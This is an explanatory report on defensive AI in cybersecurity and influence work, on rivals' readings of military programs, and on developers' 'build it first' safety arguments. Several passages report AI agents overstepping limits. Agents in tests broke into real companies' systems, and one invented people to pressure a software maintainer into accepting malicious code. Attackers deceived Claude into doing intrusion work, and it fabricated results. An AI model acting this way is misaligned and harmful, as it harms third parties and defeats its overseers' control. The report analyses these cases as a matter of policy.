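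Meta and Google had the same kind of accident with the same contractor, Irregular. Meta said in August that an error by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. Irregular told Reuters that this was the problem Anthropic had already disclosed and did not involve a "sophisticated cyber action" (Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026)). Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) describes how Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May, reportedly without taking any information. Google learned of this at the end of July and didn't think it had to tell the public, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed the break-ins in September, when The Wall Street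 Journal reported them.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately left the internet connection on during a hacking test to see what the models could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. The agent had run a small influence operation during a hacking test, though nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

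The institute found no resulting harm and shut everything down within an hour of discovering the problem, but the behavior had begun three days earlier.

Developers run these tests to find out what safeguards a model needs, and without them outsiders would know less about each new model. Safer testing is possible. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a sealed sandbox by default, confirm that each task has a solution, state the limits as instructions, and run a monitor that can stop a test in progress (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). These rules are sensible for a test range, but Britain's Cyber Shield couldn't follow the most important one, the sealed sandbox, because its red agents would work on the real systems of hospitals and power companies.

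### Stolen tools and hijacked ones

Governments and security firms lost control of offensive tools long before AI agents existed. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and kept secret. In May the exploit helped the ransomware WannaCry spread around the world and disrupt British hospitals, and in June it helped spread NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies such as the shipping firm Maersk. The United States later blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia's military for NotPetya.

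The agency had built the exploit for spying, so this is not a case of a defensive tool changing its purpose, but it does show that one of the best-funded security organizations in the world couldn't keep the exploit to itself. Defenders can also fail to act on a warning. Many organizations hadn't installed the patch Microsoft released in March, a month before the leak and two months before WannaCry.

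Cobalt Strike is a closer precedent because its purpose was defensive. It is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder inside a customer's network, with the customer's permission. The seller vets buyers, but criminals obtained copies, removed the license checks and made it a standard tool of ransomware gangs. In 2024 police from several countries got 593 internet addresses taken offline that were linked to unlicensed copies. The following year Fortra, which owns the program, said it was seeing 80 percent fewer unauthorized copies than two years before. So the spread of a defensive tool to criminals can be partly reversed, but in this case the reversal came after the program had been on sale for more than a decade.

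A program like this runs on the customer's computer, where a thief can copy it. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models on their own machines and let customers send requests, so someone who steals a customer's laptop may get the customer's access but not the model. Within days of Mythos Preview's limited release in April, Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had got into it through a contractor's system. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) says a handful of people had reportedly been using it since its launch. The provider can cut off this kind of access once it finds out, which no one can do with a copied program.

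An attacker can also talk a commercial model into helping. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group falsely told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, a claim the model had no way to verify. Claude then carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the detailed work against about thirty organizations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the model invented some of its results, so people had to check them.

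In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's account of Binance's investigation, the thieves had prepared for months, including by holding sham job interviews, and had hijacked an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacking was the only new element and that the thieves could have done everything else without AI.

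If Segal is right, the thieves only needed control of a model that Binance had already connected to its systems, not a model of their own. This matters for defensive AI because a defender's agent often needs broad permissions. A blue agent that repairs a hospital's network must be able to change settings and restart machines, and an intruder who took control of it could do the same. Limiting what each agent may do without a person's approval would reduce the damage, but it would also slow repairs.

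### Copies and equivalents

Someone who can't steal a model may be able to copy part of what it does, for example by sending it a very large number of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Google said in February 2026 that commercially motivated groups had tried this with Gemini, in one case with more than 100,000 prompts (Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it*, 2026). A developer can also reach the same ability independently by training a better general model. For a hospital, how the ability spreads matters little compared with how soon anyone who wants it can get it.

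The best public evidence comes from a simulated corporate network that British and American government testers used to test Kimi K3 in July 2026. The attack on this network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the British institute's results for two earlier American models on what appears to be the same network.

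| Model | Released | Weights | Average steps completed | Full attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Closed | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected users | Closed | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Open | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Leading American models in the July test | By July 2026 | Closed | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

K3 did slightly better than Opus 4.6, which had come out five months earlier. It also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, a little over three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, although a single success could be luck. On this test, the best open-weight model was therefore about three to five months behind the best closed ones.

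K3 was further behind at building exploits. On ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University test that uses 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32 percent overall, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. But it never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. An attacker with K3 could have made progress in a weakly defended office network but would have struggled against a modern browser.

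Woodward and Rogoyski add that the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from those models than the testers did. For a thief who can't get around the safeguards, K3 might already have been the better choice.

Later open-weight models have improved quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on November 4, was far better than K3 at exploiting flaws, even though Moonshot had removed hacking material from its training. Raschka (2026) reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that it led the open-weight models on a general index in early December. Lee's work with GLM 5.3, which turned published Firefox fixes into exploits, shows that these models can now be used to exploit browsers too, at least when the attacker can study the fix.

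Closed models have also improved, and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network on every attempt. If open-weight models stay three to five months behind, one of them should be able to break into a similar network by about the spring of 2027. It could take longer, because breaking into Zero Energy required original research and K3 was weakest at the hardest kind of exploit. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to "soon reach comparable capabilities" to those its agents used against Hugging Face.

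Governments have done little to slow this down. The US government told AI companies in August that its planned voluntary testing would not cover open-weight models, Reuters reports.

### What defenders can do in a few months

A large software maker can do a lot with a head start of three to five months. In Mosk's study, Project Glasswing participants typically published a flaw about three weeks after registering it, so they could repeat this several times before an open-weight model caught up. Each new model also renews the head start, so a defender who always has the latest one stays ahead of an attacker who has to wait.

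The available time is too short to fix everything. At the rate of extra disclosures that Mosk measured, publishing the 10,000 serious flaws that Anthropic's partners found in the first month would take 21 months. The program has many more members than Mosk could study, but even at four times that rate it would take more than five months. Partners therefore have to choose which flaws to fix, and the obvious candidates are those in widely used software that an attacker can reach from the internet.

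The head start also has to be long enough for people to install the updates. A clinic that applies updates twice a year could miss it entirely, as the victims of WannaCry missed theirs.

Defenders can't count on the full period, either. Someone may get into a restricted model within days, as apparently happened with Mythos Preview, and the NCSC has seen attackers use resold access to commercial models. Defenders can also lose access. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and organizations in allied countries lost them without warning. The models came back on July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

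Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries without a leading AI developer negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a reserve. The same arrangement would suit a hospital or a bank. It could use the strongest model it can get to find flaws in advance, and keep a weaker model on its own computers, where no government or provider can switch it off during an attack.

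## Whether military programs stay defensive, and how rivals read them

A defensive capability can end up in offensive use without anyone stealing or copying it, because its owner can repurpose it. When the owner is a military command, outsiders may not find out for years. Influence operations provide some of the best evidence of such changes, because fake accounts and websites leave traces that researchers can study.

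### What GoLaxy was selling

In April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official at Vanderbilt University, received a link to 399 pages of internal documents from GoLaxy, a technology company in Beijing. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, his colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, was "very skeptical" at first. Goldstein and Benson later made the archive public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

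GoLaxy's staff described a system that follows political discussion online, picks out influential people, writes messages for particular audiences and spreads them through fake accounts. They pitched it as a countermeasure that would help China win arguments against Western-led information operations, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

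The company started with a more modest product. By 2009 it was offering software to help Chinese officials and companies notice public anger early, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026). Officials bought such tools because uncontrolled public anger could damage their careers. Suppliers first monitored discussions, then organized comments to steer them, and later moved onto foreign platforms, partly because Chinese citizens and emigrants used those too. Some suppliers also took on military and intelligence clients. One GoLaxy analysis called "intelligent propaganda" a model for future military operations. The Communist Party could describe each step as protecting itself from hostile opinion, although the last ones took the company into other countries' politics.

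The leaked client list includes the government's Taiwan Affairs Office and a military unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan. GoLaxy denies that it answers to any government agency or has built a bot network. The Wire China (2025) found in corporate records that government entities own almost a third of the company.

It is less clear how much of the system worked. In a New York Times essay, republished in The Salt Lake Tribune as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), Goldstein and Benson called AI propaganda "operational" and wrote that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The documents include a report that tracked 634,448 posts and replies in one week before Taiwan's 2024 election, which is good evidence of monitoring. But they contain no examples of the conversations that GoLaxy's AI characters supposedly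 have with people. Taipei Times (2026) reports that GoLaxy created at least 100 such characters, while The Online Citizen describes the same 100 as planned.

Accounts of the leak also disagree about how many members of the US Congress it covered. The essay mentions profiles of at least 117 members, while The Online Citizen mentions data on all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023. Someone may have confused the number of members with the number of the Congress.

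Ohlberg's assessment is more cautious than the essay's. The fake accounts researchers found were at an early stage, and fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating fake people on Facebook. Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group that analyzed the documents, could confidently link only four accounts to the company. The leak is therefore better evidence of what GoLaxy hoped to sell than of what it was running.

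### What the American command wanted

In the essay that The Salt Lake Tribune republished, Goldstein and Benson asked researchers to map such operations, technology companies to get better at detecting machine-made content, and the FBI to help platforms find fake accounts. None of these steps requires writing propaganda. They also wanted the Defense Department "targeting foreign influence networks", which could mean anything from exposing a network to breaking into it.

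The Special Operations Command document that The Intercept reported on in the same month went much further.

| | GoLaxy | US Special Operations Command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of evidence | Leaked internal documents and pitches | List of technology to buy within five to seven years |
| Stated reason | Western information operations | Online discussion too fast for military staff |
| Messages | Written for particular audiences, spread through fake accounts | Automatic replies that support the command's aims and "suppress dissenting arguments" |
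| Individuals | Profiles of politicians, journalists and others | Information about people who try to discredit the command's messages, used to influence them |
| Simulation | At least 100 virtual characters to talk with target audiences | Models of whole societies on which to test campaigns |
| Known use | Monitoring in Taiwan, four identified accounts | None reported |

The request about individuals is the hardest to describe as defense. The command wanted a program that could get into the "profiles, networks, and systems" of people trying to counter its messages. A journalist in Manila who exposed a false American post would fit that description. Software that targeted the journalist would protect American propaganda from correction without stopping any foreign campaign.

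Dan Lessard, replying for the command, said that humans oversee its AI and that its influence work follows US law and doesn't target Americans. He didn't specify how close that oversight would be. The command wanted the software because people were too slow to respond, so a person could hardly approve every reply. Someone could still approve each campaign and set its limits, but that would be much looser oversight.

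The wish list shows what the command would like to do, though it may never get the money for these tools or find anyone who can supply them. Some American writers want the same thing. According to a summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Military Information Support Operations in Strategic Competition* (2025), a paper from the Joint Special Operations University, recommends building AI tools such as "deepfake counter-messaging" into military doctrine to achieve "cognitive superiority" over Russia and China. "Deepfake counter-messaging" could mean responding to deepfakes or using deepfakes to respond, and an official in Moscow would have reason to assume the latter.

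In *Channeling Augustus*, Yayboke agrees that defense matters but argues openly that the United States makes too little use of AI to attack. Under this proposal, AI agents would find out which online sources people in a country such as China or Russia pay attention to, then suggest whom to message and when. Yayboke would forbid using these tools on Americans, keep people in control at several points, and rule out content that encourages or excuses harm to civilians. Yayboke is a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, a company that might benefit from such work.

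These limits are stricter than the ones the American military has followed in the past.

### Earlier American programs

The US military ran influence websites long before it wanted AI to help. *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (DiResta, 2026) traces them to the Trans-Regional Web Initiative, a Special Operations Command program launched around 2008. Its first news sites, for readers in the Middle East and Asia, openly named their military sponsor. Congress nominally ended the funding in 2014, but the sites seem to have continued under new names and displayed the sponsor less prominently. By 2022, researchers had found fake accounts sharing links to some of them.

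DiResta has identified seven newer sites that probably belong to the same family. The first two launched in 2023 and disclose only that the US government pays for them. Another was for readers in Latin America. About 70 percent of its recovered articles mentioned China, and none seemed to present China's role in the region favorably. DiResta couldn't establish who directs the sites, but General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor that worked on the original program, buys advertising for all seven.

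During the Covid-19 pandemic, the same contractor handled a secret campaign whose purpose changed within months. It started as a response to propaganda, according to Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024). In March 2020 Chinese officials claimed, without evidence, that an American service member might have brought the virus to China. The general commanding US special operations in the Pacific wanted people in Southeast Asia to know where the virus came from and to be skeptical of the vaccines China was offering.

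Soldiers and contractors in Florida then used fake accounts to tell Filipinos that Chinese masks, test kits and vaccines couldn't be trusted. For about a year, the Chinese vaccine was the main one available in the Philippines. A similar campaign in Central Asia and the Middle East tried to convince Muslims that their religion forbade the vaccine. An officer involved told Reuters, "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud."

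At least six senior American diplomats had objected, but a secret order from 2019 let commanders go ahead without their approval. When Facebook complained, the military replied that many of its fake accounts were for counterterrorism and asked to keep them. The White House banned the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021. A Pentagon review later found other messages that were "many, many leagues away" from any acceptable military aim. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats, and the rules restrict messages aimed at whole populations.

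Much of Lessard's answer would also have applied to the 2020 campaign. Congress had explicitly authorized clandestine influence operations the year before, Reuters found no evidence that the campaign targeted Americans, and people rather than machines ran it. The campaign still did not stay defensive. The Pentagon has since tightened its rules, but the programs are secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether commanders follow them.

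### Campaigns that persuade few people

These programs often fail. The fake accounts that DiResta and other researchers studied in 2022 got almost no response from real people. OpenAI found that Chinese users of ChatGPT who tried to turn Americans against tariffs and data centers had little or no effect, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent over tariffs* (2026).

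The effect of the anti-vaccine campaign is unknown. Its accounts had tens of thousands of followers, but Reuters couldn't determine how many people saw the posts or whether any died because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the 114 million people in the Philippines were fully vaccinated, but an earlier scare over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos wary.

The newer American sites seem to have solved the problem of reaching people by paying for views. Posts from their main accounts on X got more than 67 million views. The Latin American site's Spanish account got 56 million of these from 227 posts, while its English account got 2,426 from 135 posts with similar content. DiResta thinks advertising is the likely explanation. The views don't show that anyone changed their mind. Some readers asked the chatbot Grok to check what they had read. Grok checked individual claims,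 many of them true, but none of the replies that DiResta reviewed mentioned that the US government was paying for the site.

A campaign can alarm another government even if it persuades almost nobody. When Reuters asked about the vaccine campaign, China's foreign ministry said it had long maintained that the US government manipulates social media. The ministry now had a well-documented example to cite.

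### How a rival tells defense from offense

Jervis's 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains when such alarm is likely to start an arms race. That depends on whether attacking or defending is easier, and whether other states can tell preparations to attack from preparations to defend. Jervis combined these conditions into four cases.

| | Attacking is easier | Defending is easier |
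| --- | --- | --- |
| Others can't tell them apart | "Doubly dangerous": even peaceful states have reason to arm quickly and strike first | States still alarm one another, but can often protect themselves without putting others in much danger |
| Others can tell them apart | Aggression may pay, but peaceful states can show that they are peaceful and get some warning of an attack | "Doubly stable": peaceful states can arm for defense alone |

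A mathematical proof that a program has no memory errors is close to the doubly stable case, because a rival can check the proof and has little to fear from it. A program that only produces malware is at least easy to recognize. Models like Claude Mythos Preview are harder to classify. Large software makers have used Mythos Preview to fix many flaws, while clinics and schools struggle to keep up with the updates. A government looking at its software industry might therefore think defending is easier than attacking, while one looking at its hospitals might think the opposite. Either way, a rival could not tell from the model itself how its owner meant to use it.

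The same applies to influence work. A health ministry that corrects a rumor under its own name is easy to recognize as defensive. If it corrects the rumor through a network of fake accounts, others will reasonably wonder what else it will use the network for.

Ben Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) argues that states often break into one another's networks even when they only want to protect themselves. Knowing what the other side's hackers are preparing helps a state stop an attack, and one of the best places to learn this is on the hackers' own computers. American intelligence broke into the computers of Chinese military hackers and used what it learned to protect American networks.

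Suppose China discovers an intruder of this kind, whose access could also be used to steal secrets or destroy data. China knows that serious attacks take a long time to prepare, so an attacker has to break in well before the attack. It can't be sure what the intruder intends, and assuming good intentions could be a disastrous mistake. It may respond by breaking into American networks to find out more, which gives the United States the same problem.

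AI could shorten the time needed to prepare a cyberattack. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on the simulated Zero Energy network, which nobody was defending, took a little over five hours. If real networks prove as easy to enter, governments will have less need to hide in one another's systems years in advance, which would remove one cause of suspicion. But a government that found an intruder might then have only hours to work out what the intruder wanted, and would be more likely to assume an attack was coming.

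A US Special Operations leader also worries about misjudgments and has warned that AI-enabled deception makes a large war more likely, Tucker (2026) reported in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. US Special Operations Command has itself wanted deepfake tools since at least 2023, according to The Intercept.

### Access to American models, seen from abroad

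Chinese and Russian companies could never get Mythos Preview because of restrictions Anthropic already had in place. It doesn't offer its services in either country, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere whose majority owners are from countries it doesn't serve. Mosk still compares the result to an export control, because a private company's rules divided a strategic technology along geopolitical lines.

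A Chinese official in charge of protecting banks might see Project Glasswing as both a benefit and a risk. Chinese banks use some of the same software as American ones, so they benefit from each published fix. But until a fix comes out, American companies know of serious flaws in Chinese banks' systems that the banks don't. The official can count the fixes but can't check whether anyone has passed the unpublished flaws to American intelligence. Mosk's data can't show this either, because they come from public records.

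Americans have the same worry about China. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to a government ministry within two days, and Western analysts fear that Chinese intelligence sees the reports. Each country can describe its own arrangement as protective.

Buchanan suggested that a government could reassure others by disclosing serious flaws it finds instead of keeping them for its own hackers. Glasswing does something similar, although a company runs it. Each fix closes a way into Chinese computers that American spies might have used, so publishing it is better evidence of defensive intent than a statement of that intent. But the official still learns nothing from it about flaws that someone has decided to keep.

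The US government can also restrict access. In June 2026, a Commerce Department license order led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, so officials may have meant to keep a hacking tool away from attackers. But the department published no criteria and at first made no exception for American allies, who were as alarmed as rivals might have been. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

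According to legal commentators, the United States had never before enforced export controls against the use of a running model, as opposed to shipments of chips or transfers of a model's weights. On June 26 the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos. Foreign customers got Fable back with tighter safeguards.

The order left defenders in other countries with weaker tools, though it gave the United States no new weapon. In this variation on Jervis's dilemma, a state makes others less secure by withholding a defense.

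Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. Until 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, and afterward it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems and Russia revived an old one, together spending tens of billions of dollars. Despite decades of alliance with Washington, European governments weren't convinced that they could always rely on GPS. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances about AI are even less credible, because the models belong to companies that also have obligations to shareholders and creditors. Countries that rely on Chinese open-weight models as a backup face a similar risk, since China could stop its companies from releasing new ones.

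Official statements do little to settle such doubts. In June 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed "groundless attacks or smears against China" and that Beijing was working to make AI "a force for good and for all". A government that planned to use AI aggressively would probably have said the same, so American officials can't learn much from it, just as Chinese officials can't learn much from Lessard's assurances.

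### A treaty that depends on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, separates defense from offense by purpose. It bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so a government may study a disease to protect people from it. The treaty has no inspectors to check whether protection is the government's real purpose.

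The Soviet Union joined the treaty and secretly ran an enormous weapons program anyway. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992.

The American case is more useful because the people involved may well have had defensive aims. In September 2001 The New York Times disclosed several secret US projects meant to help the government understand biological threats. In one, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet munition. Some American officials thought this broke the treaty, which also bans weapons designed to deliver biological agents for hostile purposes. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House concluded that the work was defensive and therefore legal. The officials and lawyers disagreed even though they worked for the same government and knew far more about the project than any foreigner did.

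Foreign governments had even less information. The United States hadn't included the projects in the annual declarations that treaty members exchange to reassure one another. In July 2001 it had also rejected a draft agreement on inspections, partly because it feared that inspectors would expose secrets of its defensive work. A government can have good reasons to keep a defensive program secret, but the secrecy makes it look as if the government is lying about the program's purpose.

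A purpose-based rule lets outsiders check some claims. A laboratory that says it is testing protective equipment doesn't need tons of material, so an inspector who found that much would know something was wrong. Similar checks can work for AI. If a military command says it only answers foreign propaganda, a platform that catches its fake accounts attacking a vaccine has evidence against that claim. If a government says its red agent only tests its own networks, traces of the agent in a foreign power company's network would show otherwise.

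Quantities are less informative for software. With enough computers, one copy of a model can become a thousand in an afternoon, so there may be no suspicious stockpile to find. Large data centers are harder to hide, and inspectors could in principle count the chips. But a data center running agents that search for software flaws would look much the same whether its owner planned to report the flaws or exploit them. Outsiders could tell the difference only later, when fixes appeared, and even then they couldn't count the flaws the owner had kept secret.

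## Whether a developer's defensive purpose is evidence of safety

Some AI companies, like governments, ask outsiders to trust a purpose that is hard to check. They justify their whole business as a kind of defense. They think powerful AI could be disastrous if the wrong people control it or if nobody does, and conclude that people who worry about this should build it first.

### The argument for building it first

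In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic says AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and calls its decision to develop AI anyway "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had applied similar reasoning to countries in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He described a coalition of democracies that would gain "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" by developing powerful AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off joining than competing.

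Amodei's later statements put more weight on the dangers. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he calls the transition to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" and doubts that society is mature enough to handle it. In September he urged the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). Other company heads made similar calls that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #81*, 2026). A developer can call for a slowdown and still want to build powerful AI first, since a leading company would keep its lead if everyone slowed down equally.

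The argument works only if others will soon build powerful AI whatever the careful developer does. The careful developer must also be able to use a lead for protection and stay careful when competitors are close behind.

### Whether others would build it anyway

Recent experience supports part of the argument. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was only about three to five months behind the best closed models at attacking a simulated network. If Anthropic had shut down in 2025, hospitals would probably still face attackers with capable models.

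But rivals move quickly partly because the leaders do. Anthropic evidently thinks a leader's knowledge can speed up its competitors. When METR, which evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, the company removed information from the published results that could "accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

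AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that constant talk of the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) makes the industry's current path look inevitable and therefore harder to oppose. AGI usually means AI that can do nearly any mental task at least as well as a person. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) expects very fast progress but also writes that people could stop the companies, or the companies could choose to stop.

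A hypothetical case shows why the effect on rivals matters. Suppose a careless developer working alone has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a careful one has a 10 percent chance. If the careful developer joins in and has an even chance of finishing first, the overall risk falls to 15 percent, counting only the winner's system. But if competition makes both of them hurry, and the risk rises to 15 percent for the careful developer and 30 percent for the careless one, the overall risk is 22.5 percent, higher than if the careful developer had stayed out.

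### Two kinds of race

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), the physicist Max Tegmark argues that if the West follows Amodei's strategy, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to win. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because the winner can't control what it has built, so both sides lose as soon as either one finishes.

This depends on Tegmark's prediction that companies will build AGI before they learn to control it. He acknowledges that Amodei also takes loss of control seriously but expects to avoid it. A commenter on the essay thought the real disagreement might be about which danger is worse, losing control of AI or living permanently under an authoritarian government. Someone who thinks such a government is much more likely could reasonably accept a race that Tegmark would refuse.

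Even if the winner can control its AI, it still has to turn its lead into protection. Project Glasswing is some evidence that it can. Its members more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, though nobody has shown that this prevented attacks. Amodei's coalition would also use its lead for military superiority. A rival government would see that as a threat, whatever the coalition intended, and might act before the gap grew.

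Tegmark proposes that countries develop "tool AI", which people can control and which helps them with specific goals. Each country would set safety standards out of self-interest, as it does for drugs and aircraft. AGI developers would have to give numerical guarantees, like the failure rates that regulators require for jet engines, and the rules would cover development as well as sale. A model that helps a bank find its own flaws sounds like a tool in this sense, but the agents that left an OpenAI test and broke into Hugging Face were not tools, because OpenAI had lost control of them.

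### Staying careful under competition

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped make modern AI possible, accepts that people of goodwill may lead some AI companies. But according to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*, he thinks a company that doesn't do what its rivals do will disappear. He wants democratic governments to make rules that apply to all AI companies.

In October, Bengio went further and urged safety-minded employees to leave. His *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) describes how he once avoided thinking about the harm his own work might do. Because he wanted to keep doing work he loved, he told himself that any catastrophic risks were remote and that others would find solutions in time. If AI developers reason in the same way, they could be sincere and still be deceiving themselves, so their sincerity is weak evidence for outsiders.

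Careful employees who leave AI companies can still affect them from outside, though their leaving may put decisions in the hands of less careful colleagues. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August, planning to join METR. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, argues that competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety. Benton thinks it was partly luck that Anthropic hadn't had an incident as serious as the Hugging Face attack.

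Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September and wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (Revkin, 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). Some senior staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that AI companies may be racing toward catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). These people have worked inside the companies, and those who stayed had reasons to keep quiet. But they are judging where the industry is heading, and others with the same access have judged differently.

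Bengio also proposes Scientist AI, a system that would make honest predictions instead of pursuing goals. According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, he now believes it could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics answer that it may arrive too late to matter, a problem Bengio shares with Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These are serious conditions, but they still let a careless company influence a more careful one's standards.

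OpenAI can answer that it has slowed down when it needed to. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and held back some larger training runs for longer. A pause like this gives outsiders better evidence of how a developer behaves than a statement of purpose does, because a careless company could copy Anthropic's constitution for free but would be less willing to leave expensive computers idle. However, the pause is not evidence of what OpenAI's next model will do.

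### Five questions

A statement like "We take security seriously" gives outsiders no assurance of safety, because no finding could contradict it. The table lists five questions that evidence could answer about three programs described as defensive.

| Question | Project Glasswing | Cyber Shield | Special Operations Command document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What can the system do? | Find and exploit flaws; completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts | Should find and repair flaws; fully autonomous repair doesn't exist yet | Only a list of wishes, including automatic replies that suppress dissent |
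| Who can use it? | About 200 organizations that Anthropic chose | Organizations that own the systems | The command |
| Has containment held? | Outsiders reportedly got access within days | Too early to know; red agents would work on real systems | Nothing known to contain |
| Who outside has checked? | Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model; Mosk studied the published flaws | None reported | None reported |
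| What happens if the purpose changes? | Anthropic can cut off a user, but it can also change its own rules | No rule announced | The Pentagon has tightened its rules since 2020, but the work is secret |

The fullest answers are about Glasswing, including an embarrassing one about containment, because its model exists and outsiders have studied it. Gaps are normal for a plan like Cyber Shield, and the British government could fill them before any agent gets access to a hospital's network, for example by publishing independent tests of the red agents. The gaps in what is known about the command will probably remain, since such programs operate partly in secret.

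None of the three has a strong answer to the last question. A stronger answer would be a contract that ends access if anyone uses the system outside its stated purpose, with an independent auditor who can enforce it. Currently, no partner can hold Anthropic to its original purpose.

An outside check can also mean anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside the company.

### What METR could check at Anthropic

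In August 2026, Anthropic published a report that rated none of the risks from its models above "low". However, it raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes two reasons for caution. Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Its best tests of whether AI could automate research had also become too easy, so they could no longer measure how much a new model had improved.

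METR examined the part about automated research, which matters because AI that speeds up AI development could create new dangers faster than people can prepare for them. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

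In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

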